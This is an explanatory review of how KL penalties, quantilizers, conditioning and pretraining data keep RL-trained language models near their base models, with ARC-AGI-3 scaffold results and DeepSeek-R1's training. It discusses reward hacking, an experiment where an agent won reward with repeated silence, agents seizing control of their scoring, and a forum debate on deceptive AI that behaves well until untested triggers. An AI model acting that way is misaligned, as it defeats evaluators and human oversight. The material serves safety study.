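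A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than this bound. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base distribution, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats also allows a model that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 38%. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a model can stay within the limit while making one output far more likely and changing most others little. A quantilizer limits the increase in each output's probability separately.

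*when to use quantilization*, a forum post on Taylor's theorems, explains when the method is the best available. If hidden effects can only be harmful, no other strategy gives a better guaranteed result for the same amount of reward. If hidden losses have a known limit, a developer may do better by choosing the output with the highest reward. But if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard rare outputs that do a lot of unnoticed good. According to the post, this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. If so, the guarantee does not hold for the kind of system that the AGI debate is about, although it could still hold for narrower jobs.

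*New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, mentions another weakness that matters for agents, which is that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, and the bound after n steps is 1/qⁿ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, a harmful sequence could become ten billion times as likely, so the bound gives no protection against most harms. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but it requires generating and scoring many complete plans before the agent acts, and the agent can't adapt its plan afterwards without a new selection.

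MIRI also considers the objection that an agent content with a "good enough" outcome might build a second agent that maximises without restraint. A quantilizer can avoid this if building such an agent is rare in the base distribution. As everywhere else in the theory, the safety comes from the base distribution. A base model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate for this distribution, provided that it gives harmful plans very low probability.

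### Rewards with extreme errors

How well a KL penalty works depends on how often the reward is wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The error is light-tailed if it becomes exponentially rarer as it gets larger, and heavy-tailed if it becomes rarer more slowly than that, which makes extreme values unusual but never negligible.

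When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can gain a huge average reward while staying almost identical to the base model. The proof raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs add at least c to the average reward, since each has a reward above t. As t grows, their probability falls, and the model's KL divergence from the base model shrinks to zero.

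For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t under the base model is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the model raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% and diverges from the base model by about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises the probability of an even rarer event to one in 100,000 and diverges by only about 0.0003 nats, for at least the same gain. If the chance were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold. The formula for the optimum also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because Z is infinite for every b.

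If true value is light-tailed, such a model can score arbitrarily well while its outputs are on average no more valuable than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result shows that such models exist, but RL won't necessarily find them. A quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but the quantilizer can stop being useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, raising the reward threshold for selecting outputs eventually makes them no more valuable on average than the base model's.

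Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value cause no such problem. If V is unbounded, true value keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. But independence is a demanding condition. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high rewards will then come almost entirely from large positive errors on middling outputs. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but selecting for reward still doesn't find the best work. Independence fails in the same way if some outputs mislead the evaluator, because the error then depends on the kind of output.

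Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, networks trained to imitate human preferences. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 passages generated by a chat model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out inputs with higher scores. Other researchers had nevertheless seen true performance fall when reward models were heavily optimised. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and value aren't independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well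 as it has.

Developers could prevent heavy tails by capping the reward, but a capped reward can still favour deception when the penalty is weak, as in the three-output example. Capping can also introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

Another option is to change the measure of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α that includes KL divergence at α = 1. Higher values of α give more weight to outputs whose probability has risen steeply. As α approaches infinity, only the largest increase counts, which is the quantity that a quantilizer caps. The paper's experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards because common reward models look light-tailed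 on familiar prompts. The experiments therefore test the mechanism but provide little evidence about how often developers will need it.

Other replies try to make the reward more trustworthy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) retrains the reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise score too high. In its tests, models trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas models trained on the original reward did much worse without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where the reward is accurate, on the grounds that a KL penalty also limits how much a model can learn. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the theory behind that approach assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward. A language model chooses among discrete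 tokens, so the proof doesn't carry over directly.

### A prior in unfamiliar situations

The results so far take the base model's probabilities as given. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a base model that only imitates people whom the developers trust. Staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people, even if the imitation is good. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of one in a million. An agent with the same probabilities as the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the people, because they would never take that action.

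Their main theorem connects this gap to novelty. It considers an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Any hypothesis H has a companion hypothesis that the people behave as H describes until some event E first occurs, and maximise the reward from then on.

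H and its companion make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change their relative weight. The companion has less weight only because it needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If that code takes 20 bits, the companion has about a millionth of H's weight. An agent can then wait for E and start maximising reward, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. Most of this divergence occurs at the switch. Once the agent has begun to act like a maximiser, the companion gains weight and the imitator assigns more probability to further maximising.

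More training data hardly helps, because all it can do is make the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. For the argument about AGI, the worrying case is an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of how it is scored. The penalty might not prevent this, even though the people the agent imitates would never do it.

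The theorem is limited because real networks are not ideal Bayesian reasoners and because a policy that exists in theory may be very hard for RL to find. To test whether the reasoning applies in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an openly available base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the base model wrote the student's, and the agent got more reward the more positive the student sounded. The agent's design kept it within a fixed number of nats of the base model over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

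With 20 nats to use, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used its nats early in the conversation, because a few empty turns were enough to make more of them likely under the base model. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations, and the authors doubt that even that fraction of real teachers would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%.

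In longer conversations with the same total allowance, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average distance per token was smaller. Developers who watch only the distance per token could miss such a change. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can make an imitator behave in simple, unhuman ways with little divergence from the base model. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are themselves simple, because the empty replies were simple for other reasons.

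The proposed repair is a more cautious imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. The cautious one keeps only the hypotheses that are plausible enough and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. For example, if three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

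The designers can make it very likely that the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses. If it is, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the people would never do, and so does any policy within a finite KL limit. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, because the cube of its probability of asking has a finite sum over all time.

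Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that combining several models might be a step towards it, but hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that the method would sacrifice some ability, and describe the goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The guarantees in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also depend on the world responding to the imitator as it would to the person. This may not hold if people treat advice or requests differently when they know an AI produced them.

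### Conditioning without a reward

If RL with a KL penalty amounts to conditioning a base model on evidence, perhaps developers could condition the model directly, without a reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* examines this plan. The user describes a situation, such as a research institute publishing a solution to some problem, and the model predicts the text that would appear in that situation. Because this method uses no reward, it doesn't train the model to please an evaluator.

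A bound like the quantilizer's applies here too. If C is the condition and P(C) its probability under the base model, then

P(x | C) = P(x and C) / P(C) ≤ P(x) / P(C).

Conditioning on something with probability q can make any output at most 1/q times as likely. This bound gets looser as we ask for better work, because better work is less probable. Competent summaries of known results are common in human writing, so the bound for them is tight. A correct solution to a problem nobody has solved might have a probability of one in a billion. Conditioning on it could then make some outputs up to a billion times as likely, so the bound gives very little protection.

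The clearest example of this difficulty is that asking for better work can change who the likely author is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a research paper was written by an AI, and that 10% of human papers and 50% of AI papers are good. If a paper is good, the chance that an AI wrote it is about 0.5%. Suppose also that people write a brilliant paper once in a million attempts and AIs once in a hundred. If a paper is brilliant, the chance that an AI wrote it is about 91%. A request for superhuman work may therefore lead the model to predict what a powerful AI would write, and that AI might be dangerous. The user can add that the author is human or that the date is 1990, but the predictor may assign a higher probability to the label being false than to a person having written the text.

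Predictions can also influence what they predict. If a respected model publishes a forecast of a bank run, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the run. Several different forecasts could each be accurate once people have read them, and accuracy alone does not favor the harmless one.

Users may also reintroduce an evaluator without meaning to. Someone who generates 1,000 continuations and keeps the most impressive one is selecting for what impresses them, much as a reward would. If one continuation in 10,000 would fool them, about one batch in ten will contain one, and they will keep it.

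## Experiments on what a base model already contains

Restricting how far training may move a model limits its capability little if the base model can already do the work, but a lot if the ability has to come from later training. The size of any agent overhang also depends on how much the base model can already do. Some experiments keep a model's weights fixed and change only the scaffold. Others compare a base model with an RL-trained version, or change the pretraining data and check whether the effect persists after later training.

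### Overhang with fixed weights

For a model with weights w, let S(w, s) be its score on some test when it runs in scaffold s, and let s₀ be a default scaffold. Zheltoukhov's version of the overhang, the gap between a model's usual score and the best that the same weights can reach, is then

H(w) = maxₛ S(w, s) − S(w, s₀).

If a model scores 20% in the default scaffold and 50% in the best one, H is 30 points.

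Nobody can try every scaffold, so an experiment gives only a lower bound on H. The result also depends on the default, since a clumsy default makes H larger without the model containing anything more. Programmers can also inflate H by writing the solution to the test into the scaffold, but then they are measuring their own ability. H excludes any ability that only further training would bring out. If RL later raised the same model's score in its best scaffold from 50% to 80%, no test with fixed weights would have revealed those 30 points.

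Some of the clearest recent tests use ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal. Their score depends on how many actions they take. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. Because the ratio is squared, a modest difference in efficiency can produce a large difference in score. For example, a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores only 25%.

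When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes an early test of scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, let them see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The first result is a large overhang by the definition above, but the second suggests that the harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games. ARC Prize decided to keep specially built harnesses out of its official scores.

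According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official set-up had its own handicap. It discarded the private reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote before each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

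OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and its headline comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, and any customer can switch them on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings, as long as whoever reports the score also reports the settings and the cost.

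In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, that lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model. Astra's features keep its hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it acts.

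| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best run in each harness gives an H of at least 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points. H could be larger, because a score near 100% can barely rise even with a better scaffold. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so some of the variation between rows may be chance, including the odd result that the no-reasoning setting scored higher than low effort in the Standard harness. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher score, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

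ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies because it tests them under the same conditions. It also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores about 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the adapter adds another 37 points.

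These results show that the software around a model can bring out a great deal of ability within days and without any training. They are weaker evidence of a sudden jump in what people can do with AI, because OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness removed something Astra had been trained to rely on. The people most likely to be surprised were those who judged the models by the benchmark. This could matter a great deal if an evaluator used a test in the weaker harness to decide whether a model should be released.

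NVIDIA reported a larger jump from a less controlled comparison. Its agent system, AVO, stores results and reasoning in a persistent memory and has a supervisor that redirects the main agent when progress stalls. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, whereas ARC Prize had measured about 30% for the same model on its hidden games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed. Developers can study the public games in advance, and a program that only replays human moves also scores 100% on them. Still, VISTA, a quite different system, completed the same 183 levels with the same model, using about 14% more actions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one design.

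A capable model can also write part of its own scaffold. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. If models get better at this, a plain scaffold that lets them run code may come close to the best possible scaffold. H would then shrink even as the models became more capable.

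Good scaffold ideas also tend to get trained into the weights. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of written step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique for prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. All the models in these game tests had gone through post-training, so their scores in a better scaffold show what the finished weights contain, but not how much of it was already in the base model.

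### One attempt and 256 attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. The average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. With ten attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 58% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both.

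The measure behind this comparison is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

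where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. They studied RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL directly after pre-training. For code and visual problems, where this direct approach works poorly, they started with models already trained to follow instructions.

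RL helped a lot when models had a single attempt at each problem, but the starting models caught up as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model changed over a longer run.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
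|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They checked 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. In a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its RL version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL version's reasoning on the two problems for which the researchers measured this.

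The results from Yue and colleagues support a milder claim than their conclusion that the base model sets the limit on what current RL can reach. When they compared six RL algorithms on new problems, with 256 attempts per problem, three did slightly worse than the base model and three slightly better, all within about two points of it. On an easier test, all six did slightly better than the base model. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved one that its starting model never did. RL added very little breadth in these experiments, but it clearly reduced breadth in only some of them, such as the longer run in the table.

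In principle, training could achieve much of this improvement under a fairly strict limit on KL divergence from the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, selecting only its correct answers takes ln 256, or about 5.5 nats, of divergence. In practice, a model trained with a KL penalty of weight 0.001 did about as well on one attempt as a model trained without the penalty, but much worse on 128 attempts. A small penalty may therefore not be enough even to preserve the base model's range of solutions.

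AlphaGo went far beyond the human games it had learned from, but RL on language models stopped near the limits of the base model. To explain the difference, Yue and colleagues point to the vast number of possible texts. An attempt that differs greatly from what the base model tends to write is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training mostly reinforces solutions the model already produces occasionally. They suggest that better exploration, more training or many rounds of interaction with an environment might change this. Agents that learn by using tools train through many rounds of interaction, so results from single-answer problems aren't enough to determine what RL adds to agents.

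*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can give a model reasoning abilities its base model lacks. A curriculum orders the training problems, usually from easy to hard, and could produce this result by making existing skills more reliable. Suppose a hard problem needs three techniques and the base model uses each at the right moment 1% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in 1,000. If RL on easier problems raises each technique to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 73% of the time. Pass@1000 would count this as a new ability, even though the base model already had all three techniques. Part of the dispute over whether RL creates ability is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability.

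### Steering a base model to reason

If the base model already contains the techniques, it should be possible to get them out without retraining it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to do this with what they call thinking models, which write out long reasoning before answering. The current version, published in 2026, covers nine pairs of a base model and a thinking model built from it, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

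The researchers first trained a small network to sort the thinking model's sentences by kind of reasoning, without telling it which kinds to look for. This produced between 5 and 15 categories for each model, meant to capture behaviour such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they then found a vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the base model's internal activations to push it towards that kind of step.

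When the combined system solves a problem, the base model writes the text while the thinking model reads along. As long as both would choose the same next token, nothing changes. When they disagree, the thinking model's activations indicate which kind of reasoning is due, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap that this recovers:

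(combined score − base score) / (thinking score − base score).

For example, if the base model scores 40%, the thinking model 80% and the combined system 70%, the system has recovered 75% of the gap.

For the four pairs in which the thinking model was trained by RL alone, the system recovered about 76% on average across three sets of mathematics problems, while steering only about 5–12% of the tokens. For four models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, it recovered only 11%, and essentially nothing for the two smallest. It recovered about 20% for a ninth model, which was trained first on demonstrations and then with RL.

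Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base can already perform, whereas distillation adds new ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar view of distillation after finding that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than its base no matter how many attempts each had. A developer who wants a system to stay close to human writing therefore has reason to watch where its training examples come from, as well as how much RL it gets.

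The 76% does not mean that a base model can reason this well by itself, because the thinking model decides when to intervene, and knowing when to check a step or abandon an approach may be most of the difficulty. The researchers also trained the vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's next tokens, so the vectors could contain some of what the thinking model learned from RL. There are so few vectors, though, that they could hardly have stored the answers. The experiment is good evidence that the components of mathematical reasoning exist in base models of this size, but it doesn't test skills that are rare in text, such as working for days on a project with tools.

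An agent may lack only better timing and reliability. Suppose each step of a 20-step job goes right 80% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent then succeeds 1.2% of the time, but if RL raises the per-step figure to 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Given 256 attempts, the weaker agent would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, so pass@256 would hardly distinguish the two. But an agent that sends emails or edits a live database can't make 256 attempts and keep the best. RL could therefore make a useless agent valuable without adding anything that Yue and colleagues would count as new, which is close to what *The agency overhang* predicted.

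### Habits set in pretraining

The hope for a strong prior depends on the base model's good habits as well as its abilities, and those habits have to survive later training. According to the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, habits should last if they don't affect the reward and erode if they lower it.

Developers could also improve the habits themselves by changing what a model reads in pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) tested this on models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tried to reduce offensive language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. The method that worked best kept the bad text in the data but labeled it. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. After training, they put the "good" marker in the prompt, so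 the model predicted the kind of text that usually followed it.

The average offensiveness score of the model's output was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers, about thirteen times lower. The researchers also took models that had completed half or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used the markers only for the remainder. Marking all the data always beat marking only the last tenth, and usually beat marking the last half. The researchers suggest that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour, but describe their evidence for this explanation as weak.

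They also compare the method to quantilization, because the model imitates a better-than-average part of human writing. The method still depends on the scorer, which may mark false text as good because it is polite.

Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to larger models and harder safety problems in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They trained a model to produce the labels itself, and used those labels to steer its output away from bad behaviour. They also edited problematic documents to add better conduct or moral commentary. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum commentary on this work, reports that both papers consistently found pretraining more effective than fine-tuning. It suggests that the problem of giving an AI the intended goals may now be basically solved.

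The commentary's main reason is that a model that learns to predict a fixed set of documents gains nothing from an evaluator's errors. If 99% of the examples show good behaviour, we should expect about 99% good behaviour in similar situations. This is an advantage, but 99% may not be enough for an agent. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that none does is 37%.

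The commentary replies that people build reliable systems from unreliable parts, for example by having several AIs vote. If three AIs each make a bad choice 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will choose badly 2.8% of the time. Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, though, and if they always fail together, the majority will still choose badly 10% of the time. The commentary also accepts that behaviour becomes less predictable in situations unlike anything in the training data, which is where Cohen and colleagues expect an imitator to fail.

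Researchers from Geodesic Research, Cambridge, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves as an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of documents. Models trained on ordinary data behaved in misaligned ways 45% of the time on the researchers' tests. Removing documents about badly behaved AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

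Most of the difference survived further training to behave well, with models whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI keeping roughly a fourfold advantage. Adding the documents only towards the end of pretraining, with a tenth of the data, gave about half the benefit. The effect of documents about bad AI was less stable, and in some conditions training on them left the finished model slightly better behaved. When the researchers fine-tuned the improved models on harmless material, the good behaviour remained. Earlier experiments had found that models tend to slip back under further training towards their base behaviour, which in this case was good.

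These results fit the KL formula's prediction, since the later training either rewarded good behaviour or was unrelated to it. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that gets more reward by deceiving its evaluator. By the arithmetic of the earlier three-output example, a fivefold drop in deception would let a developer weaken the KL penalty by only about a fifth. Leading models are also much larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and companies may give them far more RL than these experiments did.

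One commenter in a forum discussion of the results raised a problem that more data of the same kind may not solve. A base model could learn to predict an AI that is truly well behaved, or one that pretends to be until it is sure nobody is testing it. If both would act identically in every training document, the documents can't change how likely one is relative to the other.

A defender of the method answered that stories can include the opportunities a deceiver would be waiting for. If a deceiver would seize half its chances to take power, a story in which an AI lets ten such chances pass lowers the odds that it is a deceiver by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The defender added that waiting forever is a poor strategy for a deceiver, because people keep getting better at inspecting models and a rival might act first.

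The commenter replied that a cleverer deceiver would wait for a situation that no document contains. His example was a convincing argument against the training method, because developers who had one would stop using it. Ten thousand stories without that trigger would leave the odds unchanged, just as more data failed to rule out the companion hypotheses in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The defender had suggested that a model might stop distinguishing two characters that never behave differently. The commenter granted this for the sake of argument but asked why the model should keep the honest one.

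## How leading systems were built, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, developers of leading systems have put increasing effort into what comes after pretraining. Their technical reports show how far they let a model move away from its base model, and sometimes give the reason.

### Loops around GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, programmers ran GPT-4 in agent loops such as AutoGPT. Seth Herd, who writes about the safety of such agents, predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that these loops would make the model far more capable. He was struck that BabyAGI, one of the best known, took only about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. He called the existing loops limited and error-prone, but expected that within a year the internet would be full of bots pursuing their own projects.

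Most of the loops never got much better. In a review he later added below the post, Herd reported slower progress than he had expected and gave two technical reasons. First, agents couldn't make sense of web pages from the underlying code, and developers lost time working around this until models could look at the page as an image. Second, people often reason step by step but seldom write all the steps down, so ordinary text gives a base model too few examples to learn from. Herd thinks this is why written reasoning worked well only after special training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

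This agrees with the steering experiments of Venhoff and colleagues, in which base models could carry out the steps of reasoning but didn't use them at the right times. A loop can call a model repeatedly, but it can't supply timing that the model hasn't learned. The 2023 loops also left GPT-4's weights unchanged. The model was their starting point, and it was also a constraint simply because nobody trained it further.

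### DeepSeek-R1 and a reference that moves

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Developers normally train a model to imitate good answers first, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

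In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Simple rules gave a reward for a correct final answer and for using the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared the attempts at the same question by calculating an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

For example, if 4 of 16 attempts score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the question has no effect on that training step.

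R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although no rule directly rewarded either habit.

DeepSeek used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. It explains that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

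The earlier formula for the optimum shows what this does to the base model's influence. Training to the optimum against the base model p₀ gives p₁ ∝ p₀ exp(r/b). If p₁ then becomes the reference, the next optimum is p₂ ∝ p₁ exp(r/b), which equals p₀ exp(2r/b) up to a constant. After n rounds,

pₙ(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(n r(x)/b).

A single round with a penalty of b/n would give the same result. R1-Zero's run had 26 rounds, so by this arithmetic its penalty tied it to the base model 26 times more weakly than the penalty's weight suggests. The penalty was weak even for one round. With b = 0.001, the relative odds of two outputs whose rewards differ by 1 could change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. Real training stops far short of the optimum, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so these figures describe how much change the penalty would permit, not how much occurred. DeepSeek's penalty could slow the model's movement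 away from the base model, but it did little to keep the model close to it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained on these examples, then ran RL again with an added reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance. Another round of training on examples added writing and general questions, and a last RL stage added rewards from models of human preferences.

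R1's reasoning sounds human partly because it was edited after RL had found the solutions. DeepSeek says it chose a first-person style because users find it more engaging, and warns that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should. So reasoning that sounds human is poor evidence that a model stayed close to human writing throughout its training.

To prevent reward hacking, DeepSeek relied mostly on its choice of rewards and on stopping early. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale RL. It used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Stopping early limits how far training moves a model, but only as long as the developer is willing to forgo more reward.

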